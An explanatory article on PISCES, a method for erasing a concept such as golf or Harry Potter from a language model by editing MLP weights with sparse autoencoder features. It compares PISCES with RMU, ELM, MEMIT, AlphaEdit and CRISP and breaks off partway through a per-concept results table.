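# PISCES: erasing a concept from a language model by editing its weights

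## Concept erasure and the parts of a language model it acts on

PISCES, short for Precise In-parameter Suppression for Concept EraSure, is a method for making a language model stop producing knowledge about one chosen subject. It changes some of the model's weights, the numbers that are set during training and used in every later computation, without further training. Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*. The five researchers, from Tel Aviv University, New York University and the University of Oxford, posted the paper in May and published it that November at EMNLP, a conference on language processing.

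The PISCES paper defines the task as changing a model so that it cannot generate correct information about a target concept, while its other knowledge and abilities stay as they were. A refusal meets the first requirement, and so does a confident wrong answer. The definition covers only what the model generates, so a model that meets it might still pick the correct answer from a list. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (Suslik, Shafran and Geva, 2026), a follow-up from the Tel Aviv group, sets a stricter goal. The change must be in the weights and resist attempts to recover the knowledge, and accuracy on questions about the concept should fall to the level of guessing.

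The PISCES paper defines a concept as a group of features, examples or words that people can understand, that share a property, and that one can locate inside the model's internal representations. Its examples are Harry Potter, Sunday and guns. Whether a subject meets the last condition depends on the model. If the model has no separable representation of the subject, the subject falls outside the definition and PISCES has nothing to edit.

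The PISCES paper motivates concept erasure with the example of a chatbot for children, which should not discuss guns even though the underlying model learned about them from its training text. Copyrighted and sensitive material raise the same problem. A developer could instead filter the data before training, but this takes large amounts of computing and access to the training pipeline, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals. Erasure works on a finished model. It could also be used for censorship, a risk the PISCES paper acknowledges.

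### Why earlier approaches fell short

The most common way to remove knowledge from a language model is to fine-tune it, that is, to train it further. The developer trains the model on text about the target concept, called a forget set, with an objective that suppresses the knowledge. A second body of text is used to preserve the model's other behaviour. This work grew out of privacy research on deleting the influence of particular training examples. Gur-Arieh and colleagues object that fine-tuning also changes parameters unrelated to the concept, which harms general ability and knowledge of related subjects. They also call the result shallow, because the update isn't directed at the weights that encode the knowledge. The knowledge often survives and comes back after a clever prompt or a little more training. RMU and ELM, two of the methods they compare with PISCES, are fine-tuning methods.

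Knowledge editing methods such as MEMIT and AlphaEdit are more targeted. They treat a fact as a subject, a relation and an object (uranium, atomic number, 92) and adjust weights to change it. This is suited to correcting a list of facts, but removing the concept of uranium altogether would require listing every relation involving uranium that the model has learned.

Older methods remove attributes such as gender from a model's representations, usually to reduce bias. They find a direction that a linear classifier can use to predict the attribute, then project it out. Early work did this to the vectors for single words, and later work to the model's internal activations. An attribute like gender is much narrower than everything a model can state about ancient Rome. These methods also edit the representations, whereas PISCES edits the parameters that produce them.

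The methods most similar to PISCES also use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which splits a model's internal vectors into more readable components called features. They apply the SAE at run time, decomposing the model's activations as it processes text so that the operator can turn down the features that belong to the unwanted concept. Gur-Arieh and colleagues list three drawbacks. This kind of steering can make the text less coherent, running a large SAE alongside the model takes computing power, and anyone who has the weights can run the model without the steering, because it leaves the weights unchanged. The third drawback seems the most serious for models whose weights anyone can download.

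### MLP layers as a store of knowledge

PISCES therefore edits the weights themselves, and it needs a way to tell which of them matter. The models in question are transformers. They handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and carry a vector of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. Each layer adds two things to that vector: the output of an attention module, which brings in information from other tokens, and the output of a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token's vector separately. PISCES edits only the MLPs. Leaving out constant terms, one can write an MLP's output for an input vector x as a sum:

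MLP(x) = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ = Σ aᵢvᵢ

Each vᵢ is an MLP vector, a row of the layer's output matrix that has the same length as x and is fixed across inputs. Each aᵢ is a single number, the activation of neuron i. The layer computes it from the input by taking the dot product of x with row i of its input matrix and passing the result through a nonlinear function (newer models add a gating step). Because aᵢ scales vᵢ in the output, a permanent edit to vᵢ makes a difference only on inputs where aᵢ is well away from zero. A weight edit may therefore affect text about golf and leave text about cookery alone.

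The idea that these layers store knowledge comes in large part from Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. They describe the two matrices of an MLP as a memory. The rows of the input matrix are keys that match patterns in the text, and the MLP vectors are the values that a match retrieves. To test this, they sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, collected the 25 text openings that activated each key most, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one for every key. Some keys matched a particular final word, others a topic such as television shows. The evidence about the values was weaker. In the upper layers, the token that an MLP vector favoured most was the one that actually followed its key's strongest example in up to 3.5% of cases, compared with 0.0004% expected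 by chance. In the lower layers the agreement was close to zero.

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, examined the content of the MLP vectors more directly. Annotators read the 30 tokens each sampled vector favoured most. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, 37% of those tokens fitted a recognisable concept, against 16% for random vectors. One vector, for example, favoured coffee, tea, soda, burgers and sushi. The researchers also cut the toxicity of GPT-2's text by almost half by increasing the weight of just ten vectors, which shows that the vectors influence what the model writes.

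These experiments used small, older models, and they show that MLP vectors carry conceptual content but not that they carry all of it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues name the restriction to MLPs as a limitation of their method, since attention heads also appear to store knowledge. Suslik and colleagues make a similar case for token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input.

### Mixed neurons and sparse autoencoders

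Erasing a concept such as golf by deleting MLP vectors is difficult because one vector can be involved in several concepts. The GPT-2 annotators found only about 1.1 concepts per vector, but they could count only the patterns they recognised, and most of the tokens they read fitted no pattern. *Decomposing Language Models into Understandable Components*, by the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Deleting that neuron's MLP vector would disturb all four kinds of text, and might not completely remove even one of them, because other vectors can hold parts of the same concept.

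*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) offers one explanation for mixed neurons. The researchers trained very small networks on artificial data, for example with five features to fit into two dimensions. When each feature occurs only rarely, a network can represent more features than it has dimensions, because overlapping features seldom appear together. The researchers named this superposition. It is still unclear whether superposition explains mixed neurons in large language models. Barez and colleagues classify it as a hypothesis and cite work in which mixed neurons arise even though there are enough neurons for every feature. PISCES relies only on the weaker claim that concepts correspond to directions that do not line up with single neurons.

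A sparse autoencoder is a tool for finding such directions. It is a separate network with two parts. The encoder converts a vector into a much longer list of numbers, one for each feature in a large dictionary, and most of these numbers are zero. The decoder converts the list back into a vector by adding up the features:

x ≈ m₁w₁ + m₂w₂ + … + mₖwₖ

Here w is a feature's direction, and m measures how strongly that feature is present in x. Training penalises errors in the reconstructed vector and the use of many features at once, which is meant to make each feature stand for one human-understandable idea. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2023) stresses that this training needs only recorded activations, without labels, and reports that the resulting features were more interpretable than those of comparable methods.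 The PISCES paper calls any component that does this job a disentangler. The paper uses Gemma-2-2B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, two small open models from Google and Meta, because other researchers had already trained SAEs on the output of every MLP layer in them. PISCES applies these SAEs to the MLP vectors themselves.

In theory, the disentangler is invertible, meaning the original vector can be recovered exactly, but real SAEs fall well short of this. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) found that the public SAEs reproduced 70% of the variation in a middle layer's MLP outputs in Gemma-2-2B and 59% in Llama-3.1-8B.

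The same researchers doubt that SAEs offer much over a model's own neurons. The two scored similarly on the same set of interpretability tests. For instance, simple classifiers detecting properties such as sentiment reached about 85% accuracy on Gemma's SAE features and 83% on its raw neurons. This weakens the argument that an SAE is the only sensible starting point, but it doesn't show whether the same holds for erasure, because none of the tests involved removing a whole concept from the weights.

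### Reading a feature through the vocabulary

SAE features are unlabeled, so PISCES uses vocabulary projection to find the ones that concern the target concept. A transformer ends with an unembedding matrix E, which converts the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's score, the more likely it is to come next. Multiplying a feature's direction w by E also gives a score for every token, u = Ew. The feature makes the highest-scoring tokens more likely and the lowest-scoring ones less likely.

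PISCES illustrates this with the concept "Culture of Greece" in Gemma. The top tokens of one feature are "Greek" and "Greece" in several spellings and capitalisations, along with the German stem "griech" and the French word "grecque". A reader can guess from these tokens what the feature stands for, without seeing which texts activate it.

Researchers more often interpret a feature by collecting the texts that activate it most, which can give quite a different answer from vocabulary projection. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, show a feature that is active on sentences about business competition and makes words about war more likely, as in "bidding war". Across several models, they found that activating texts were generally the better guide to what triggers a feature, while vocabulary projection was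 the better guide to its effect on the model's output, which is what matters for erasure. Projection also takes only one matrix multiplication. It is less reliable in early layers, where directions may not yet have the meaning they have at the end of the model. The near-zero agreement that Geva and Schuster's team found in lower layers is consistent with this.

### What counts as a good erasure

A model reduced to gibberish would give no correct answers about golf either, so accuracy on the target concept cannot be the only measure. Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues judge an erasure method on four things:

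- Efficacy: how far accuracy falls on questions about the target concept.
- Specificity: how well other knowledge survives, on similar subjects (*The Lord of the Rings* when the target is Harry Potter) and on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge.
- Output coherence: whether the edited model still follows instructions and writes fluently.
- Robustness: whether the knowledge stays gone after further training on related text that omits the answers.

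## How PISCES finds a concept in the weights and edits it

PISCES starts from a text about the target concept and ends with new values in the MLP output matrices. The operator collects tokens that stand for the concept, uses them to pick SAE features, finds the MLP vectors that contain those features, and rewrites those vectors. A person chooses the starting tokens and discards unsuitable features, although Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe the feature search as automated.

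### From an article to a set of features

The forget set is the concept's Wikipedia article. A program splits it into tokens, drops common words such as "the" and ranks the rest by TF-IDF, a score that is high for tokens frequent in this text but rare in others. The operator picks two to five tokens by hand, preferably from near the top. For "Culture of Greece", Gur-Arieh and colleagues picked "Greek" and "Greece", which ranked first and second, and "Athens", which ranked eleventh. The program adds other capitalisations of these tokens, and tokens whose embeddings point in a similar direction. In the Greek example, this added "Athenian" and "Griechenland", the German name for Greece.

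The program next projects every SAE feature in every layer onto the vocabulary. It compares the token set with each feature's highest- and lowest-scoring tokens, since a feature that makes Greek words less likely is also about Greece. A feature with more than four matches becomes a candidate. The operator reads through the candidates and discards any that mix concepts, which typically takes less than a minute. The researchers rejected one feature because "Greece" appeared alongside Italians, Americans, Egyptians and Tajikistan. The program then edits out each remaining feature on its own and drops from the list any whose removal significantly lowers the score on a validation set of MMLU questions. For Gemma, the number of features left across all layers ranged from 4 for Ancient Rome to 17 for guns.

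Selecting the features by hand is quick, but the PISCES paper doesn't test how much the outcome depends on who selects them. The released code, *PISCES* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues, 2025), takes the chosen features as an input to its editing function, and its demonstration covers only the erasure of Harry Potter. Suslik and colleagues reused the released features when they ran PISCES again in 2026, so their results don't test the effect of the selection either.

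They also warn that someone looking for Harry Potter features may accept one about wizards and magic in general. To avoid this, their own method first has a language model describe a feature's tokens without the concept's name in the prompt, then uses a second prompt to check whether the description fits the concept. A PISCES operator knows the concept from the start and so may make this mistake.

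### The evidence for selecting by output

PISCES picks features by the tokens they promote or suppress, not by the texts that activate them. A study of feature descriptions by Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues supports this choice. They had a language model describe each feature from either its vocabulary projection or its activating texts. They then amplified the feature while the model under study continued open-ended prompts such as "I think", and did the same with two random features. A judge model had to pick which of the three resulting sets of texts matched the description, with a 33% chance of guessing correctly.

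For SAE features of Gemma's residual stream (the running vector that each layer adds to), the judge picked the right set 57% of the time using descriptions from vocabulary projection and 49% using descriptions from activating texts. But PISCES uses SAE features of MLP outputs, for which the figures were 37% and 35%, each with a margin of error of about two points. The researchers suggest that MLP layers change the residual stream gradually, which may make their features harder to steer.

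So for the kind of feature that PISCES edits, this test gives little reason to prefer one type of description over the other. However, the test used randomly chosen features, while PISCES keeps only features with a recognisable list of tokens, and these are probably easier to interpret than the average feature.

### Selecting the MLP vectors

Each layer has its own SAE. PISCES runs the encoder on every MLP vector in the layer, which gives a value mᵢ for how strongly a chosen feature is present in vector vᵢ. If M is the largest of these values, PISCES selects every vector for which

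mᵢ ≥ τ · M

The operator sets the threshold τ (tau) to a number between 0 and 1. PISCES edits a vector if it passes the threshold for at least one of the chosen features. Raising τ from a low value toward 1 narrows the edit from many vectors to only the strongest.

Editing every vector could damage the model's other abilities, because an SAE never reproduces a vector exactly and the small errors could add up across the 9,216 MLP vectors in a Gemma layer. The threshold for editing a vector is relative, so the highest-scoring vector always passes, even if no vector in the layer contains much of the feature.

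### Writing the edit

In each selected vector, PISCES replaces the feature's value mᵢ with

−(s_f · s_a) · μ · M

Here μ (mu) controls the strength of the edit, and the two signs, each +1 or −1, make it work against the concept:

- s_f is +1 if the concept's tokens are at the top of the feature's vocabulary projection, so that the feature promotes the concept, and −1 if they are at the bottom.
- s_a is the sign that the neuron's activation aᵢ has most often while the model processes the forget set.

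The second sign is necessary because the layer multiplies each MLP vector by its activation, which can be negative. When it is, a vector that seems to promote golf suppresses it, and a negative feature value would promote golf. The rule therefore flips the value for vectors whose activation is negative more often than positive. The edit still promotes the concept on any input where the activation has its less common sign. The main text of the PISCES paper gives the simpler value −μ · M and includes the signs only in an appendix.

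The SAE's decoder then converts the full list of feature values back into a vector, and PISCES replaces the original row of the output matrix with this vector. The edited model has the same size and structure as the original and runs without the SAE.

An invented example shows the effect. Suppose that a feature promotes golf words and that three MLP vectors contain it with values of 2.0, 1.2 and 0.3. Their neurons all have positive activations on golf text. With τ = 0.5 the threshold is 0.5 × 2.0 = 1.0, so PISCES selects the first two vectors. With μ = 10 it sets the feature's value in both to −10 × 2.0 = −20. If each neuron has an activation of 0.5 on some sentence about golf, the contributions along the feature's direction change as follows:

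| MLP vector | Feature value before | Feature value after | Contribution before | Contribution after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.0 | −20 | +1 | −10 |
| Second | 1.2 | −20 | +0.6 | −10 |
| Third | 0.3 | 0.3 | +0.15 | +0.15 |

Setting μ to 0 would delete the feature from the selected vectors, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues didn't try this. For each concept and model, they tested ten values of μ from 4 to 50 and ten of τ from 0.2 to 0.95, and kept the combination that best balanced efficacy, specificity and coherence on validation questions. Suslik and colleagues searched μ from 4 to 60. In both cases, even the weakest edit adds an opposing component four times as large as the feature's highest original value. "Erasure" is therefore a loose description of the change to the weights, because the edit replaces the golf component with a much larger one that works against golf.

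The idea comes from run-time steering, where earlier researchers suppressed features by giving them negative values. Suslik and colleagues, using their own method, similarly found that subtracting more than the concept's full share often worked better than subtracting exactly that much. So plain deletion may well be too weak, but neither search tested plain deletion for PISCES.

The edited vector also makes golf words less likely in any other text that activates the neuron. If that text is Korean, this probably does little harm, because golf words were unlikely there anyway. A neuron that responds to both golf and tennis is more of a concern, because the two subjects share vocabulary.

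### Can an SAE read a single MLP vector?

The SAEs were trained on the outputs of whole MLP layers, but PISCES applies them to single MLP vectors. Gur-Arieh and colleagues justify this by pointing out that the outputs are weighted sums of these vectors, so the vectors lie in the same space as the training data.

This argument would be enough if the encoder were linear, because the feature values of a weighted sum of vectors would then be the weighted sum of their feature values. The PISCES paper does write the encoder as a single matrix multiplication, but the SAEs it uses also set small values to zero. Gemma's SAEs have a cut-off for each feature, and Llama's keep only a limited number of the largest values. A feature can therefore be clearly present in a layer's output even though the SAE gives it a value of zero for every vector that produced that output. Being in the same space also gives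 the argument little support when a layer has 9,216 vectors of only 2,304 numbers each, since together they can cover every direction.

*Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024) gives evidence that SAEs inaccurately decompose vectors unlike those they were trained on. It examines steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. These vectors are much shorter than ordinary activations, and the common way of making them, subtracting one set of activations from another, removes components that are present on every input. Scaling the vectors up corrects their length but doesn't restore the missing components. A single MLP vector could have the same two problems. PISCES's relative threshold should make differences in length matter less, but it can't supply missing components.

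Suslik and colleagues applied one of Gemma's public SAEs to another set of weights, the token embeddings. The SAE reproduced 74% of the embeddings' variation but gave usable features for only four of eight concepts. For Harry Potter, it had features for magic and witchcraft but none for the cluster of names, such as Hogwarts and Dumbledore, that their own method found. The argument from sums doesn't apply to embeddings, so PISCES has a stronger case for using an SAE on MLP vectors. Still, the result shows that an SAE can reconstruct weights fairly well and miss the concept.

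The best support for PISCES is that its edits lower accuracy on the target concept far more than on similar subjects. This would be hard to explain if the SAE were picking vectors more or less at random.

A smaller mismatch is that PISCES edits instruction-tuned models, which their developers trained further to follow requests, but uses SAEs trained on the base models. This is true for both Llama and the 2B Gemma model. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) includes SAEs trained on an instruction-tuned model only for the larger 9B size. For Gemma, the mismatch seems to matter little. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports a test that replaced the activations of both versions with SAE reconstructions. The loss added, a measure of how much worse the model then predicts text, was 0.863 for the base model and 0.886 for the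 instruction-tuned one. The test covered only activations, so it doesn't show how well the SAEs work for interpreting weights.

### What the edit misses

When PISCES decodes an edited vector, it writes the SAE's approximation into the model. Any part of the original vector that the SAE failed to capture is lost, even if it is unrelated to the concept. Adding only the decoded change in the feature's value to the original vector would avoid this loss, but the PISCES paper describes a full reconstruction.

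PISCES also depends on the SAE having a feature for the concept. For uranium, some of the features PISCES found were about nuclear matters in general. The search may also miss a suitable feature, especially in early layers, where vocabulary projection is less reliable. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge these limits and suggest adding other ways of interpreting features or replacing the SAE with a better disentangler.

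PISCES leaves the rest of the model unchanged, including the attention modules, the token embeddings and the MLPs' input matrices. A neuron that responded to golf before the edit can therefore still respond to it. Leaving the input matrices unchanged may matter, because Suslik and colleagues, who built a related method that edits both MLP matrices, found that editing only the input matrix tended to remove more knowledge than editing only the output matrix.

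### Computing cost

Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimate the number of arithmetic operations that each method needs:

| Method | Gemma, 1 concept | Llama, 1 concept | Gemma, 10 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PISCES | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 5 × 10¹⁴ |
| MEMIT | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 1.9 × 10¹⁵ | 4.8 × 10¹⁵ |
| AlphaEdit | 5.9 × 10¹⁴ | 2.4 × 10¹⁵ | 5.8 × 10¹⁵ |
| ELM | 2.6 × 10¹⁵ | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 2.6 × 10¹⁶ |
| RMU | 2.8 × 10¹⁵ | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 2.8 × 10¹⁶ |

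To erase one concept from Gemma, PISCES uses less than a fifth of the operations that RMU uses. Each further concept adds very few operations, because PISCES has to project all the features onto the vocabulary only once.

The estimate for PISCES covers the projection and the editing but not training the SAEs, which the researchers say would add a lot to the total. The comparison is therefore fair only for models that already have public SAEs, such as Gemma and Llama. The table also leaves out the search for good settings. On a single GPU, Suslik and colleagues needed 11 to 21 seconds to apply RMU once, and 60 to 65 minutes to tune it for one concept. If tuning PISCES takes similarly long, the compute needed for the edit itself hardly matters in practice.

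### CRISP, a fine-tuning alternative

*CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025) also uses SAE features to change the weights, but does so by fine-tuning, without decoding any MLP vectors. It selects the features automatically. Ashuach and colleagues presented the method in July 2026 at ACL, a conference on language processing.

CRISP selects SAE features without anyone having to choose tokens or read through candidates. It needs two collections of text, one about the target and one about harmless related material. If the target is expert-level virology, the second collection is general biology. CRISP runs both through the model and counts how many tokens activate each feature. It takes the features whose counts in the target text exceed those in the other collection by the most, then keeps those whose total activation is also much higher in the target text.

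The fine-tuning then minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

L = α · L_unlearn + β · L_retain + γ · L_coherence

The first is high when the chosen features are active on the target text. The second is high when the model's internal vectors on the harmless text differ from the original model's. The third does the same for a small set of sentences about the target domain, to keep the model's writing fluent. CRISP uses a technique called LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights fixed during training.

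CRISP avoids some of the weaknesses of PISCES. It applies the SAEs to activations, which they were trained on, and never writes an SAE's reconstruction into the weights. It also trains the model to suppress a feature on the target text while preserving its behaviour on harmless text, whereas a PISCES edit takes effect wherever the neuron is active. But CRISP needs a training run and a well-chosen second collection of text. CRISP took Suslik and colleagues about a minute per concept, three to six times as long as RMU.

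The two methods can also disagree about which features belong to a concept, because CRISP chooses features based on the texts that activate them. Two of the features it chose for dangerous biology in Gemma had top tokens and published descriptions that suggested other subjects, flowers for the first and financial crises for the second. Ashuach and colleagues checked the activating texts and found that the first feature was also active on passages about viral replication, and the second on passages about poisoning and terrorism. A PISCES operator judging by the top tokens would probably have rejected both.

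## Results against RMU, ELM, MEMIT and AlphaEdit

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared PISCES with two fine-tuning methods, RMU and ELM, and two fact editors, MEMIT and AlphaEdit. They didn't test the simplest alternative, an instruction in the prompt telling the model to avoid the concept. Such an instruction is useless once someone else has the weights, but for a children's chatbot it is the obvious first thing to try, and a refusal would count as success under the paper's definition. The results therefore compare PISCES only with other methods that change the weights, and don't show whether an operator who controls the prompt needs any of them.

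### How the four rivals work

RMU, short for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, comes from Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, who wanted to remove knowledge that could help with biological and cyber attacks. It fine-tunes the model until text about the target produces useless internal vectors. Before training, the developer picks a layer and draws a random direction r of length 1, which stays the same throughout. The loss has two parts, which *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sets out as follows:

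L_forget = ‖h′(x) − c · r‖², for text x from the forget set

L_retain = ‖h′(x) − h(x)‖², for other text x

Here h is the layer's activation in the original model, h′ is the same activation in the model under training, and c sets the length of the random target vector. The first part pulls the activations on forget-set text toward c · r. The second holds the activations on other text where they were. Training minimises the weighted sum

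L = L_forget + α · L_retain

and changes only the chosen layer and the two before it. The later layers stay as they were, but on text about the target they now receive much the same meaningless vector whatever the text said.

Li and colleagues tested RMU on multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects. For the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr, accuracy on the biology questions fell from 63.7% to 31.2% (guessing gives 25%), while the MMLU score fell by only one point. However, accuracy also dropped sharply on MMLU's virology and computer security questions. They had used general Wikipedia text for L_retain, so the training did not show the model which virology knowledge was harmless. Later work found similar imprecision. *Improving the Robustness of Representation Misdirection for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025) reports that a single token from the forget set can make an RMU-trained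 model misbehave on a harmless question. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) argues that RMU changes activations without regard to the features in them.

ELM, or Erasure of Language Memory, works on the model's output probabilities. Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, train small add-on matrices so that, on forget-set text, the model predicts the next token more like a novice and less like an expert:

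P_new(x) ∝ P(x) · (P(x | novice) / P(x | expert))^η

The two conditions are prefixes such as "This text is written by a specialist in bioweapons", and η sets the strength. Other loss terms preserve the model's predictions on other text and, in smaller models, keep its writing fluent when a user asks about the erased concept.

MEMIT (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022, *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*) treats an MLP's output matrix as a memory that returns a value for each key, where the key encodes the subject of a fact. Given a list of facts, it calculates the weight change that makes their keys return new values while changing the values of other keys as little as possible, and spreads the change over several layers. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) makes preserving those other values a constraint instead of a trade-off. It estimates the keys to protect from 100,000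 Wikipedia facts, collects them in a matrix K₀, and allows only changes Δ for which Δ · K₀ is practically zero.

MEMIT and AlphaEdit were built to insert facts into a model, so they need some adaptation to erase them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues followed the procedure of ConceptVectors, an earlier benchmark. A copy of the benchmark's instructions on the software index Ecosyste.ms lists two variants of MEMIT, one of which uses a dummy string as the new answer.

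### Concepts, questions and tuning

*Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced ConceptVectors, which pairs hundreds of concepts with individual MLP vectors that encode them. Hong and colleagues found that existing unlearning methods barely change these vectors and mostly suppress the knowledge while the model runs, whereas directly damaging the vectors removes it. Two of them, Hong and Geva, later worked on PISCES, which extends the idea from whole vectors to features inside them.

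Five of the eleven concepts in the PISCES experiments come from this benchmark: Ancient Rome, baseball, the culture of Greece, golf and the Republic of Ireland. The other six are Harry Potter, a common test case for unlearning, and five sensitive subjects: cannabis, gambling, guns, pornography and uranium. Hong and colleagues argue for inspecting a model's parameters as well as its answers, but the PISCES paper measures only what the edited models write.

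OpenAI's o3 wrote simple questions, each with one correct answer, about every concept and about similar subjects. The researchers checked 5% of them by hand and found no errors. Each edited model answered 50 test questions per concept in its own words, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash compared the answers with the correct ones. To check Gemini's judgments, three graduate students assessed 120 of the same answers. Gemini had a winning rate of 0.67 (p = 0.027) in a statistical test that compares a model with a randomly selected human annotator, which the researchers considered good enough. This check didn't cover the coherence scores, which a language model gave to responses to 50 everyday tasks, such as giving three steps for staying healthy.

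For each method, the researchers tried about 100 combinations of settings per concept and model, and kept the one that best balanced efficacy, specificity and coherence on separate validation questions. This is a more careful comparison than many method papers offer. Tuning matters for these methods. Gandikota and colleagues found RMU ineffective at erasing Harry Potter, but noted that they might not have searched widely enough for good settings.

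Using a single Wikipedia article as the forget set may have favoured PISCES. PISCES uses the forget set to choose tokens and work out the signs of activations, so one article is plenty. ELM and RMU train the model on the forget set, and their developers used far more text. Gandikota and colleagues used 3,000 passages from the novels to erase Harry Potter, and Li and colleagues used a collection of research papers for biology. RMU and ELM might do better with more text, but the PISCES paper doesn't test this.

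### Average results

The table gives each score as a percentage of the original model's score, with 95% confidence intervals. Lower is better for concept accuracy, and higher is better for the other three.

| Model and method | Concept accuracy | Similar subjects | MMLU | Output coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemma-2-2B-it** | | | | |
| PISCES | 14.3 ± 4.3 | 84.1 ± 5.0 | 97.2 ± 1.7 | 98.8 ± 0.9 |
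| RMU | 21.8 ± 5.2 | 77.2 ± 5.2 | 92.3 ± 1.7 | 99.4 ± 0.3 |
| ELM | 15.0 ± 4.4 | 53.9 ± 5.2 | 89.3 ± 1.7 | 99.3 ± 0.5 |
| MEMIT | 16.1 ± 4.5 | 38.0 ± 4.9 | 56.9 ± 1.5 | 49.5 ± 25.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 24.5 ± 5.5 | 40.1 ± 4.9 | 57.0 ± 1.5 | 76.1 ± 10.5 |
| **Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct** | | | | |
| PISCES | 7.7 ± 2.8 | 87.6 ± 4.7 | 99.4 ± 1.5 | 99.3 ± 0.6 |
| RMU | 8.3 ± 2.9 | 86.7 ± 4.8 | 99.3 ± 1.5 | 98.7 ± 0.8 |
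| ELM | 21.2 ± 4.4 | 71.1 ± 5.1 | 98.2 ± 1.5 | 98.0 ± 0.9 |
| MEMIT | 24.5 ± 4.7 | 58.7 ± 5.2 | 92.8 ± 1.5 | 88.5 ± 17.4 |
| AlphaEdit | 73.6 ± 6.3 | 77.2 ± 5.0 | 80.7 ± 1.5 | 80.9 ± 17.7 |

On Llama, PISCES and RMU are practically tied. PISCES is ahead on all four measures, but by less than one point each time.

On Gemma, PISCES has an advantage. ELM erases the concepts about as well (15% against 14.3%) but loses almost half the accuracy on similar subjects. RMU does less damage to similar subjects than ELM but leaves more of the target knowledge in place. PISCES retains more accuracy on similar subjects than RMU (84.1% against 77.2%), though the confidence intervals overlap, so the lead could be smaller. PISCES also leads RMU by five points on MMLU, which is well outside the margins of error.

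The paper's abstract reports a gain in specificity of up to 31%. This figure appears to come from the comparison with ELM on similar subjects in Gemma, where PISCES leads by 30 points in the table. PISCES leads RMU, the better rival on this measure, by 7 points on Gemma and 1 on Llama.

The survey by Barez and colleagues, whose first author also worked on PISCES, makes another overstatement when it describes accuracy on the erased concepts as "near-chance". Chance is close to zero on open-ended questions, so a model that keeps 14% of its original accuracy on average is still some way above chance.

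The two fact editors, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, did badly. MEMIT reduced Gemma's MMLU score by over 40%, and AlphaEdit left Llama with almost three quarters of its knowledge of the concepts. AlphaEdit works well for editing individual facts. Fang and colleagues report that 98.9% of its edits succeeded when they changed 2,000 facts in Llama 3, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT. The poor results here fit the argument that a list of facts is the wrong unit for erasing a whole concept.

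The ranking of RMU and ELM also seems to depend on the task. When Gandikota and colleagues removed hazardous biology knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ELM lowered accuracy to 32.2% and RMU only to 46.2%, and ELM preserved more of the MMLU score. In the PISCES experiments on the closely related Llama 3.1, RMU erased far more than ELM, with about equal MMLU scores. Differences in the target, the amount of text and the tuning could all contribute to this reversal, so the near-tie between PISCES and RMU might not hold on other tasks either.

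### What the edited models write

Sample answers from Gemma show differences that don't appear in the averages. When asked for the first name of Draco Malfoy's father, the original model correctly answers "Lucius". After PISCES, it answers "Lionel" in an otherwise normal sentence. After ELM, it calls the question a classic joke and prints a string of asterisks and quotation marks. After RMU, it repeats that the question is a bit of a riddle. After MEMIT, it still answers "Lucius".

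A model edited with PISCES also tends to change the subject. When asked which area of a golf course contains the cup, it describes a pool table and answers "pocket". When asked for Ireland's best-selling rock band, it names the Beatles and the UK.

These are only a few published examples, but they show that the coherence measure misses the loss of fluency on the erased concept. ELM scores 99.3% for coherence on Gemma because the test consists of everyday tasks unrelated to that concept. Gandikota and colleagues tested fluency on the erased subject by having a second model measure how predictable the text was. Lower scores mean more fluent text, and on Zephyr the score rose from 6.0 in the original model to 10.9 after ELM and 24.8 after RMU. PISCES has no comparable figure, though its sample answers are the most fluent of the five methods.

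Fluent wrong answers satisfy the definition of erasure, but they may not be desirable. A user who doesn't know the books has no reason to doubt "Lionel", whereas an obviously broken answer or a refusal would at least show that something is missing.

### Differences between concepts

The averages combine very different outcomes. These are the results for PISCES on Gemma, again as percentages of the original scores. Alignment is the share of the selected features that the researchers judged to represent the target concept itself rather than something broader or different.

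| Concept | Features | Alignment | Concept accuracy | Similar subjects | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ancient Rome | 4 | 0.50 | 2.7 | 76.7 | 100.0 |
| Golf | 9 | 1.00 | 3.8 | 85.3 | 100.0 |
| Harry Potter | 5 | 1.00 | 4.5 | 78.5 | 97.3 |
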